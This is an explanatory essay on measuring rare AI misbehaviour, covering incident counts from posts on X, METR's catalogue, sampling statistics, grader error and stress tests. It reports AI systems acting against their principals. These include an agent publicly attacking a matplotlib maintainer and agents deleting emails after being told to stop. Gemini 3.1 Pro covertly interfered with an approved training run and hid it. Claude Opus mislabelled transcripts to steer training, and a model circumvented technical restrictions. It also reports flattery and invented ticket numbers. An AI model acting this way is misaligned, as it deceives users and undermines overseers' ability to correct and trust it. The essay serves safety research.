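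Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. Models that behave well in ordinary conversations may also tend to behave well when the stakes are high, in which case WildChat measures something broad enough to predict both. Or, more cautiously, ordinary faults may largely determine Petri's overall score too. A model might lose points in Petri's scenarios mostly for inventing facts or agreeing too readily to requests, and only occasionally for resisting oversight.

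Common faults very likely determined at least the WildChat ranking, because the sample was too small to include many rare ones. A behaviour that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies would appear, on average, 0.5 times in 10,000. The agreement therefore means that Petri ranks models much as a count of their common faults would, but it doesn't show that Petri measures the rare and serious misconduct it was built to find.

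To separate the two explanations, researchers could rank the same models using only the serious behaviours in Petri's score, such as undermining oversight or acting to preserve themselves, and compare that ranking with WildChat's. If the rankings still agreed, the first explanation would look more likely. If they no longer agreed, ordinary faults were probably responsible for the original agreement. A more direct test would be to train a model to invent fewer facts, changing nothing else, and see whether it also undermined oversight less.

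Release dates could also explain the agreement. Alignment scores improved over time on both measures, so two tests with little else in common could rank models similarly just by placing newer models above older ones. Release dates also explained much of the variation in Zhu's capability scores. Comparing only models released within a few months of each other would help rule this out, but 11 models are too few for that.

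The grader might also have favoured OpenAI's models. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading with o3 and got nearly the same order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. The match with Petri, a rival company's tool, is better evidence against a large bias.

Even if the two rankings matched perfectly, both could be inaccurate for real use. Nobody has compared WildChat or Petri with production traffic for the models from other developers.

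### Incidents that people post online

Some researchers search for failures directly instead of trying to collect a representative sample. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for failures on X, formerly Twitter, where users often post screenshots of an AI system doing something alarming. The three work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. The UK AI Security Institute funded the project.

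They define scheming as covertly pursuing misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the developer or user wants. Real cases are rare and hard to prove, so they also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only covert or only misaligned. An agent that openly ignores an instruction to stop would qualify.

The study collected 3,391,950 posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. Each post mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or an alarmed reaction, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discarded 94.6% of them, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence.

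A post that makes a claim without a screenshot or transcript scores at most 2. To score 5, a post must show clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, and a scheming-related explanation must be more likely than an innocent one, though the behaviour may be minor or the evidence incomplete. Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted the 895 posts that scored 5 or higher. After removing duplicates, they had 698 separate incidents.

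| Score | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 516 |
| 6 | 152 |
| 7 | 29 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 |

Nearly three quarters of the incidents only just met the threshold. A threshold of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a threshold of 7 would have left 30.

The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which didn't ask for anything like this. In a lower-scoring case, Grok spent months giving a user invented ticket numbers and review times for edits that no human team was reviewing.

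To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. Claude's scores agreed with their consensus slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. This suggests that scores for typical posts are reliable, but 52 posts are far too few to measure a low rate of false alarms. If Claude gave a 5 or more to even 0.2% of the posts that deserved less, about 365 of the 895 incidents (41%) would be false.

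Removing duplicates was difficult too. One story, about an agent that deleted a user's emails despite repeated orders to stop, accounted for 112 posts. The software merged six unrelated cases of Claude deleting data, and the researchers had to separate them by hand. They also split five posts about the coding service Replit into five incidents, although they described two of the posts as later reports of events already on the list and another as a round-up of several companies' failures. Mistakes like these probably change the total by only a few incidents.

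Incidents can also be hard to interpret. An agent that wipes a database may have pursued its own goal against the user's wishes, or it may have misread an instruction. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told the scorer to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, but they concede that incompetence might explain several of the most damaging cases better than scheming does.

The posts can still show that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory. They include several apparent examples of models treating ordinary use as a test. In one, Gemini's reasoning included the assumption that the user was testing it and a plan for looking objective. Ordinary use therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will treat a conversation as real.

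### More incidents, or more reports?

The study's best-known result is a 4.9× rise in incidents, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. This doesn't show that models became five times as likely to scheme, because calculating a rate would require the number of tasks in which a model could have schemed, including those in which it didn't, which people rarely post about.

The number of posted incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often it misbehaves, and how often they tell anyone:

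posted incidents = tasks × incidents per task × share of incidents posted

Suppose that agents become more reliable over five months, but people use them much more and get into the habit of sharing their failures. (All of these figures are invented.)

| | October | March |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks given to agents | 10 million | 50 million |
| Incidents per task | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Actual incidents | 10,000 | 25,000 |
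| Share of incidents posted | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 |
| Posted incidents | 50 | 250 |

Posted incidents rise fivefold, although each task is half as likely to go wrong.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to control for changes in posting by comparing the 4.9× rise in incidents with two broader trends. Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7×, and posts about AI that included any negative reaction rose 1.3×. Relative to the screened posts, incidents became nearly three times as common. A general increase in complaints about AI can't explain the whole rise, because complaints grew much less than incidents did.

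This correction works only if reports of scheming would otherwise have grown in line with complaints in general, which seems doubtful for these months. OpenClaw, a popular open-source system for running agents, appeared in November 2025, and several companies released stronger coding agents during the study. A person who moves from asking a chatbot for recipes to letting an agent run their inbox may not complain more often, but their complaints will be about different things, such as deleted emails. People may also have learned from viral stories what to photograph. In the invented example, dividing the fivefold rise by 1.7 would still suggest that incidents had become 2.9 times as common, even though the true rate per task had halved.

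Later figures are another reason for caution. The project continues as the Loss of Control Observatory. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), summarises the observatory's August update. The observatory recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July. In the 30 days to August 7 it recorded an average of 11.3 a day, slightly more than the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March.

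June's figure is about 5.3 a day, so the count roughly halved after March and then doubled. Agent use is unlikely to have halved by June. Models might have behaved better for a few months and then worse, but changes in what people chose to post seem at least as likely. That summer, OpenAI and other developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during security tests, which may have made users more likely to report problems of their own.

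The true number of incidents is almost certainly much higher than the count on X. Employees often can't share their company's work, and many users don't post on X or wouldn't recognise the behaviour as worth reporting. The posts are also a biased sample. If an agent conceals something successfully, its user won't know to post about it, so the method is least likely to catch the most competent deception.

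### Catalogues of incidents

Catalogues add some editorial judgment, but their totals depend on what editors look for and what companies disclose. The AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news stories, added 148 entries between May and July 2026, not all of them for recent events (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). An earlier roundup from the AI Incident Database (2026) describes a concentrated search of news sources in the Balkans and southeastern Europe for cases that the editors had missed. A yearly rise in entries may therefore only reflect searches in more languages.

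Catalogues also differ in what they count as one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that builds its entries from news coverage. The monitor lists the observatory's 306 incidents for July as a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

METR has a smaller and more selective catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which covers cases where an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. It began as part of an assessment of AI companies in February and March 2026. METR rates each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception. The ratings depend on how much oversight it would have taken to stop or discover the behaviour.

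Of the 44 incidents so far, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. That is encouraging, but the catalogue would be much less likely to include a case in which an agent did erase the evidence.

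The catalogue is also only partly a record of ordinary use. Eighteen of the cases come from METR's own capability tests, where it picked the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post, and companies supplied the last 2 anonymously. The large number from Anthropic mostly reflects how much it published and doesn't mean that its models behave worse than others. A company that disclosed nothing would have no such cases listed.

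The companies clearly know of many more cases. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were working with outside researchers to examine tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by their models (Parekh, 2026, *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood*). The definitions surely differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable with METR's 44, but a catalogue of public disclosures clearly contains only a tiny part of what developers can see.

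### Sharing results without sharing conversations

Developers could give outsiders much of what they need without publishing anyone's conversations. The simplest way would be to publish how often each behaviour occurs in production. For GPT-5.4, the previous model's rate was about as good a forecast as a full simulation. With that rate, outsiders could probably forecast the next model's behaviour better than they can with WildChat. They would have to trust the developer's grader, unless the developer ran one they supplied on the private logs and released only the totals.

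Sheahan and Carroll suggest that developers also use their logs to validate public datasets, as OpenAI did with WildChat. Each developer would need to do this for its own models and repeat it as people's use of AI changes. A newer public dataset with longer conversations and tool use would make this validation more worthwhile. The volunteers would still be self-selected, but comparing their conversations with private traffic would show how much that matters for each behaviour.

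Neither proposal would help with open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. No company has logs of that use, so reports from users and victims may be the only record. Matias and Zhang argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) that open models and agents urgently need independent incident reporting. They cite a demonstration at the University of Toronto in which publicly available models, running locally, powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread between devices.

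## What do tests and ordinary traffic each miss?

Logs and replays can only reveal failures that occur in the conversations a developer samples. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would probably miss it, but it would happen about 100 times a day in a product that handled a billion conversations daily.

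### Sampling for rare failures

If a failure has probability p in each conversation, the chance that a random sample of n conversations contains at least one case is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has a 9.5% chance of including at least one case. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30 million conversations, or roughly three divided by the failure rate. Such a failure is nearly 300 times rarer than the threshold above which Williams and colleagues expected their audit to find new behaviours.

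Tests can also miss rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses AdvBench as an example, a public set of 520 prompts written to elicit harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such prompts is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 prompts would still have a 59% chance of a perfect score.

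The reassurance a perfect score gives depends on which failure rates the developer is trying to tell apart. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1% or 0.5%. After 520 prompts with no failures, the probability of the higher rate drops from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability of the higher rate only drops to about 44%.

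These calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but benchmark writers often produce many versions of the same request. If the prompts came in groups of ten similar ones, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, Kaur's correction would reduce the 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 274 independent ones.

A developer can do much better by sampling heavily from risky conversations and then correcting for having done so. The correction uses the fact that

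overall rate = sum over all groups of (share of traffic × failure rate in the group)

Suppose 0.1% of conversations are about a risky subject and the model fails in 1 of every 10,000 of these. If it never fails elsewhere, the overall rate is 0.001 × 0.0001, or 1 in 10 million. A sample of 100,000 risky conversations would contain about ten failures, and multiplying the failure rate in that sample by 0.001 gives an estimate of the overall rate. A random sample would need 100 million conversations to contain as many failures. Even with ten failures, the 95% interval is fairly wide, at roughly 0.5 to 1.8 failures per 10 million conversations.

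Oversampling also reduces false alarms, a problem for any forecast of a rare outcome, such as a suicide attempt. If a grader wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations, the risky sample would produce about ten false alarms along with its ten real failures, while the random sample of 100 million would produce about 10,000 false alarms.

This method's weakness is that the developer has to know where the risk is. If the remaining 99.9% of traffic fails once in 20 million conversations, the true overall rate is 1.5 in 10 million, and the estimate misses a third of the failures. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for future versions of deployment simulation.

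### Rare replies to a single prompt

A model can also give different replies to the same prompt, because it chooses its words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

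Generating 10,000 replies to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful replies more often, then weighted each reply by how likely the real model was to produce it:

estimated rate = (1 ÷ k) × Σ h(x) × P(x from the real model) ÷ P(x from the unsafe version)

Here k is the number of sampled replies, and h(x) is 1 if reply x is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unsafe version gives a particular harmful reply 10% of the time and the real model gives it 0.01% of the time. Each occurrence then counts as 0.001 of a failure. If the reply appears 100 times in 1,000 samples, the estimated rate is 100 × 0.001 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

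The estimates matched those from direct sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. But the method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. It also works best when the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the real model.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a newer method that uses the difference between a model before and after safety training. It reverses and exaggerates the effect of the training until failures become common, then estimates the real rate from the results. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. With about 1,000 labelled replies, the method could estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000.

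Both methods estimate the risk for a given prompt, but that risk can change greatly with the wording. Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of responding harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the chance to 28%. A developer who tested only the original wording would have badly underestimated the risk.

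Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address this variation between prompts. They estimate how risky the worst prompt in a large deployment will be from a much smaller test set. For each test prompt, they measure the probability p of a harmful output, even if the model almost always refuses. Among the riskiest prompts, this probability tends to follow a pattern:

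−log(−log p) ≈ a + b log n

where p is the probability that only 1 in n prompts exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest test prompts and extend it. For example, the rise in p from the top 1% of prompts to the top 0.1% helps predict the top 0.001%, which is roughly the worst prompt in a deployment of 100,000.

In one study that used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Even forecasts this imprecise could warn a developer about a failure that never appeared in testing. But most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, and the test prompts came from the same source as the simulated deployment. Real users may ask for things that the test set doesn't cover.

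None of these methods shows how often people will send a particular prompt, so a forecast would also need data from usage logs. Angell and colleagues say it would be valuable for future work to apply their method to a realistic model of users' prompts.

### Typical and maximum performance

Even a perfect estimate of how often a model fails in ordinary use wouldn't show what someone could get it to do by trying hard. Industrial psychologists have studied a similar problem in people. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli (1988) distinguished between typical performance, how someone works from day to day, and maximum performance, how well they work when trying as hard as they can. People show their maximum performance when they know someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and only have to keep it up for a short time.

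Sackett and his co-authors compared test performance with everyday performance in more than a thousand supermarket cashiers. Electronic checkout records showed how quickly and accurately the cashiers worked during normal shifts. The cashiers also took a timed test with a standard set of groceries. Their test speed correlated with their everyday speed at only about 0.3 or less, so it explained at most about a tenth of the variation in everyday speed between cashiers.

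Motivation is probably part of the reason. In *Working Hard and Working Smart*, Klehe and Anderson gave 138 people an internet search task and found that motivation rose significantly under maximum-performance conditions. If everyone is trying hard, differences in ability should matter more. *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance* (Beus and Whitman, 2012) combined earlier studies and found that ability was more strongly related to maximum than to typical performance.

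For AI models, this distinction resembles the one between propensity and capability, except that much of the extra effort can come from the user. Most people who get a refusal give up or ask for something else, but someone determined to misuse the model can reword the request and try again. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request once in 1,000 attempts. Someone who asks once has a 0.1% chance of getting it, while someone who asks 3,000 times has a 95% chance. A log of single attempts would correctly show that the model is safe for people who ask once, but would be a poor guide to what a persistent user could get.

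A clean result on an ordinary benchmark isn't much better evidence than ordinary traffic about whether somebody could make the model produce a harmful output. As Kaur points out, a lack of failures barely changes the probability that they could.

A skilled attempt to break the model's safeguards is more informative, provided it would usually succeed on an unsafe model and fail on a safe one. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team has a 90% chance of breaking an unsafe model and a 10% chance of breaking a safe one. If the harm rate in question were 1 in 1,000, one failed attempt by this team would be as reassuring as about 4,400 clean prompts. If the team's chance were 90% for both models, its failure would provide no evidence. Developers can estimate the team's chance of breaking an unsafe model by having it attack one they know has the dangerous ability, but Kaur found that they almost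 never report this figure.

It is hard to say how closely existing tests resemble real attacks. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found them very different. But those queries came from ordinary use, and the benchmarks are supposed to represent people with harmful intentions. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with instead.

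### The case for contrived stress tests

Some testers go further and invent situations that no user has yet created. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests of this kind. The tests used the auditing tool Petri to place models in fictional workplaces, where the models secretly altered an experiment, helped conceal fraud, mislabelled data, or encouraged an employee to leak confidential information.

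In the experiment scenario, the model is a research agent at an AI company. It has objected to a planned training run on ethical grounds, but the project's leaders have decided to go ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once. The other ten models never interfered covertly in 200 runs, though several blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team.

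The mislabelling experiments matter for every method that uses a model as a grader. Lynch and colleagues chose 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction, such as a request to help with mass surveillance. They asked other models whether Sonnet had followed the instruction, which it never had. When they told Claude Opus 4.8 that a "no" would be used to train future models not to refuse, it gave the wrong answer 74.4% of the time. When they told it that a "yes" would be used this way instead, it was wrong 3.3% of the time.

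This would have been much harder to see clearly in ordinary logs, because the researchers needed to change the stated consequence while keeping the transcript and the correct answer the same. Models from other companies made far fewer errors when given the first warning (1.1% to 14.4%). But Lynch and colleagues had selected transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so the difference doesn't show that other models are generally more reliable graders.

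The situations in these tests may never occur in deployment. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and adapted some scenarios to particular models. Jones and colleagues warn that such searches can find behaviours too rare ever to come up in practice. Another concern is that models may suspect they are being tested. In 12 of the 20 runs of the experiment scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test.

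Lynch and colleagues accept these limitations and describe the cases as "early warning signs". They argue that developers should measure and fix such failures before giving agents more authority. They also point to the real agent that published an attack on a matplotlib maintainer after he rejected its work, which would also have sounded contrived a few years ago.

This is a good reason to run stress tests, but their results don't predict how often a model will covertly interfere once deployed. If the conflict in the experiment scenario arose in one of every million agent sessions, and a model secretly interfered in half of those cases, covert interference would occur once in two million sessions. The stress test doesn't measure how often the conflict arises. It estimates only how often the model interferes when it does, and that estimate is uncertain after 20 runs. Gemini's 11 covert cases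 have a 95% interval of about 34% to 74%, and a model with no cases in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%.

The one-in-a-million rate can also change quickly. If a company gives agents control of more experiments, such conflicts will become more common, even if the model stays the same. Estimates of the risk based on past logs would then be too low, while the stress test would at least have shown how the model tends to respond.

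### Failures that tests missed

In other cases, tests missed a problem that appeared only when people used the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that could work on difficult problems for very long periods. When earlier models ran into a technical restriction, they usually stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes found a way around the restriction. OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had missed this behaviour, which appeared while a limited group of staff was using the model.

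OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole task, because each step can look harmless even when the user would never have approved the overall result. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

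This case is strong evidence that a fixed set of tests can miss an important behaviour, but it doesn't clearly favour ordinary use over testing, because one of the incidents happened while the model was working on a public benchmark of research ability. The unwanted behaviour was visible in what the model did during the task, which is another reason to read the logs of benchmark runs as well as their scores.

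Like the incidents users post online, the known cases may be the easiest to find. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the model mostly seemed to get around restrictions to deliver its results, which drew attention to what it had done.

Feedback from ordinary users can also be misleading, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when an update to GPT-4o made the model much more sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, praised bad ideas and sometimes encouraged their doubts, anger or impulsive decisions. Many users complained publicly, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

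OpenAI attributed the sycophancy partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, so these ratings can reward flattery. OpenAI thought the new signal had weakened another signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Two checks before release failed to detect the model's sycophancy. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to decide on releases specifically measured sycophancy. A trial with a small group of users also suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and user data.

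Ordinary use thus produced both the ratings that hid the problem and the public complaints that revealed it. The ratings measured whether people liked an answer when they read it, not whether it was good for them. The complaints were more informative because people explained what was wrong. A simple contrived test, in which a user proposes an obviously bad idea and asks for an opinion, could probably have detected the problem before release.

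Cases like these make tests look worse than they are, because companies and journalists report surprising failures much more often than correct forecasts. Suppose tests catch 18 of 20 problems in a new model, the developer fixes those 18 before release, and users later find the other two. Anyone who reads only about problems in released models will see two failures of testing and none of its 18 successes. The 18 fixed problems won't appear in the usage logs either. To measure how often tests work, researchers would need a record of every problem found before release as well as those found afterwards.

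### New abilities and limited release

A new ability can make both old tests and old traffic unreliable. Users don't usually ask a model for things they know it can't do. If earlier models lost track of a task after an hour, the old logs will contain few requests for week-long tasks, and test writers will have had little reason to create scenarios that long.

Oversampling doesn't solve this, because reweighting can't recover situations missing from the data. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss rare risks from a new ability if the old conversations don't bring out that ability. Old prompts can still reveal some new faults, as they did with calculator hacking, but that fault required only an ordinary question and a browser tool.

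A limited release lets a developer observe a new model in real use before most people have access to it. If a small group has 300,000 conversations with the model, the developer has a 95% chance of encountering a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, but only a 3% chance of encountering one that occurs once in 10 million. A limited release is therefore a good way to discover fairly common failures, but it can't rule out rare catastrophic ones.

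The first users may also differ from later ones. A company's own engineers give a model different work than the public does, and they may be more likely to notice when something goes wrong. More importantly, a limited release reduces harm only if someone is monitoring the model and can stop it in time. OpenAI could pause its long-running model because it ran on OpenAI's own systems, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't take them back.

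A company also needs a way to find failures that it hasn't thought to look for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this by examining users' reactions. A model looks for conversations in which the user becomes more upset or discouraged, then checks whether ChatGPT did something wrong. In one example, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and the macro deleted entire rows. The mistake became obvious only when the user ran the code and reported that all their data had gone.

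Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. It is sensible to check these conversations first, but worsening mood is a weak signal. Suppose, using invented percentages, that mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and that 10% of those contain a violation, compared with 5% of all others. Checking only the conversations where mood worsened would miss about 82% of all violations, and nine in ten of those checked would contain no violation.

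Sheahan found that more capable models were better at identifying real problems and judging their severity, so the method may improve. In a check of the method, models given only the text of conversations found some known differences between GPT-4o and its successors, such as GPT-5's less friendly tone. But a search that starts with unhappy users is likely to miss sycophancy, because people who enjoy flattery have no reason to become upset.

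## Where does the comparison with psychiatry hold, and where does it fail?

Psychiatrists who favour passive sensing and AI researchers who favour production traffic make much the same argument, but they forecast very different things. A clinician can consult a patient's history, whereas a new model has no record of its own. However, a developer can copy, rerun and retrain a model. These differences affect which lessons from psychiatry apply to AI.

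### A patient's history and a model's predecessor

Relapse studies compare patients with their own past. *Beyond Detection* (Adler, Yang and colleagues, 2024) helps explain why this may work better than comparing people with one another. It cites a study that found more than 1,030 different combinations of symptoms among 3,703 people with major depression. The most common combination occurred in only 1.8% of them. Two people with the same diagnosis may therefore have different symptoms, and a change in sleep or movement that signals depression in one may not do so in the other.

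People also use rating scales differently. One clinician Adler and colleagues interviewed pointed out that one person's 10 may not be another's. In some studies they reviewed, adding a little of a person's own data to the training set improved predictions for that person.

A developer has no such data for an unreleased model. The closest substitute is the previous model's record, which is a bit like predicting a patient's outcome from an older sibling's file. This works well when successive models are alike, but it can't predict a sudden change. For example, Williams and colleagues measured a 17.9-fold rise in extremist content from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, from about 0.1 to 2.0 cases per 100,000 replies.

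How much one model's record reveals about another also depends on what the developer wants to predict. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) estimates that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in capability results is specific to each model, since models mostly do badly on the same subjects. For tests of how agents act, the share is about 97%. A predecessor's record therefore probably predicts a new model's weak subjects better than it predicts the model's conduct as an agent. However, successive models from one company may resemble each other more than these figures suggest.

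The comparison with relapse detection becomes much closer after release, when the developer has a baseline for the model itself and can look for weeks in which some behaviour departs from it. The likely causes still differ, because a patient's illness can worsen while everything around them stays the same, whereas a released model's parameters stay fixed until the developer updates them. A change in the model's behaviour therefore usually comes from its instructions, tools or users. A developer can look up when a system prompt changed, which is much easier than finding out why a patient has stopped sleeping.

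### Running the same situation again

A patient who relapses after a sleepless week and a family quarrel can't live through the week again without the quarrel. The closest clinical method to such a repeat is an N-of-1 trial, in which one patient alternates between treatments and the clinician compares the periods. But the patient carries memories, and perhaps after-effects, from the first period into the second.

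A developer can run a model a thousand times from exactly the same starting point, then change one detail and run it a thousand more times. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong files in 10% of runs when a search tool fails and in 2% when the tool works. With 1,000 runs of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 6 to 10 percentage points. Because only the tool's response differed, the developer also knows that the tool's failure caused the extra deletions.

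Williams and colleagues used this advantage when they had GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations, and found that most of their largest errors came from the replay system. By contrast, when a relapse alarm fails in a new group of patients, the cause could be the phones, the patients' circumstances or the illness itself, and researchers can't hold two of these fixed while changing the third.

Repeating a test gives the developer a precise answer only about the situation tested. Models often respond quite differently after small changes in wording, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) emphasise in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*.

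### When the forecast and the outcome share a method

To compare forecasting methods, researchers need a trustworthy record of what actually happened. Neither field quite has one.

In the suicide studies, participants answered questions about their mood and later about suicidal thoughts. Someone who tends to choose high numbers will probably do so both times, and this shared method variance makes the early answers look more predictive than they are.

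Suppose people's real state accounts for two thirds of the variation in their depression scores, and a stable habit of giving high or low answers accounts for the other third. Suppose also that a person's real state now correlates at 0.4 with their real state in three months. The correlations with the later questionnaire would then be:

early questionnaire: (0.4 × 2/3) + 1/3 = 0.60

perfect sensor of the real state: 0.4 × √(2/3) ≈ 0.33

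The sensor would appear to predict much worse than the questionnaire, although it measured the person's real state without error. The numbers are invented, so they show only that a shared method could produce a large gap. Questionnaires also don't always predict better. Hsin and colleagues cite a study of 50 young adults in which sleep data from a motion sensor predicted later suicidal thoughts modestly better than the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard questionnaire.

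Replacing self-report with clinicians' judgments wouldn't clearly solve the problem. In field trials that Adler and colleagues cite in *Beyond Detection*, the reliability of clinicians' diagnoses was questionable or unacceptable for 9 of 23 disorders. One clinician they interviewed described a patient who, on the same measure, denied suicidal thoughts to a research assistant but admitted them to the clinician. A study that used the answers given to the assistant would have marked a sensor wrong for correctly detecting the danger.

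Deployment simulation has a similar weakness. The same GPT-5 graders labelled both the simulated replies and the real ones, so a consistent mistake affects the forecast and the outcome alike. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relationship between the rate a grader reports and the true one:

measured rate = (sensitivity × true rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

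A grader's sensitivity is the share of real cases it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean replies it wrongly flags. Suppose a behaviour actually occurs in 40 of every 100,000 real replies but only 20 of every 100,000 simulated ones, so the forecast is half the true rate. The table shows what three graders would report.

| Grader | Simulation | Production | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
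| Makes no mistakes | 20 | 40 | 2× |
| Misses half of the real cases | 10 | 20 | 2× |
| Wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 clean replies | 120 | 140 | 1.17× |

The missed cases halve both rates, so the error still looks like 2× when the developer compares them, and the comparison can't reveal that both rates are too low. The false alarms are more misleading because they add about 100 to each figure, which makes a poor forecast look nearly right.

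False alarms on this scale can't explain most of the published results. GPT-5.4's measured rate for self-harm content was only 3.7 per 100,000, so false alarms can't have been more common than that. False alarms could still make up a large share of the few replies the grader flagged. They could also matter for more common behaviours, such as fabricated facts (322.3 per 100,000).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample, estimating the grader's error rates from it, and using those to calculate the true rate. This is difficult when the behaviour is rare. In the example, the actual false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 corrects the measured 140 per 100,000 to 40. If the developer estimated the false-alarm rate at 1.3 in 1,000 instead, the corrected figure would be about 10. Estimating the false-alarm rate to within about 20% would take around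 100 false alarms, so people would have to check roughly 100,000 clean replies.

A grader may also miss more of one model's misbehaviour than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore distinguishes between using one correction for every model and estimating a separate one for each.

In Williams and colleagues' study, any grading errors specific to one model's writing would have favoured simulation. The simulated and real replies both came from GPT-5.4, so such errors would have affected both. The competing forecast was the rate measured in replies from the previous model, GPT-5.2. Simulation did not beat that forecast, despite this possible advantage.

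For some behaviours, a developer has an independent check comparable to hospital admissions in psychiatry. For example, the tool log shows whether the model ran a search it claimed to have run.

### Asking patients, and asking models

In the studies of suicidal thoughts, patients' daily answers predicted those thoughts much better than wristband data did, probably only partly because the answers and the outcome were both self-reported. Someone can also feel hopeless well before it affects how far they walk.

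People can also be wrong about themselves, or unwilling to tell the truth. A clinician told Adler and colleagues about a seven-year-old who insisted she stayed in bed all night, although her mother said she was always tired. A wrist sensor showed she was awake at night, and it turned out she was playing with the dogs. Two weeks after her mother took the dogs out of the room, the girl was sleeping fine. The sensor was useful because the clinician had a specific claim to check and could ask what was going on.

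Researchers often question AI models in a similar way, by describing a dilemma and asking the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answers don't show how safe an agent built on the same model would be. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that supplies the model with information and carries out its commands.

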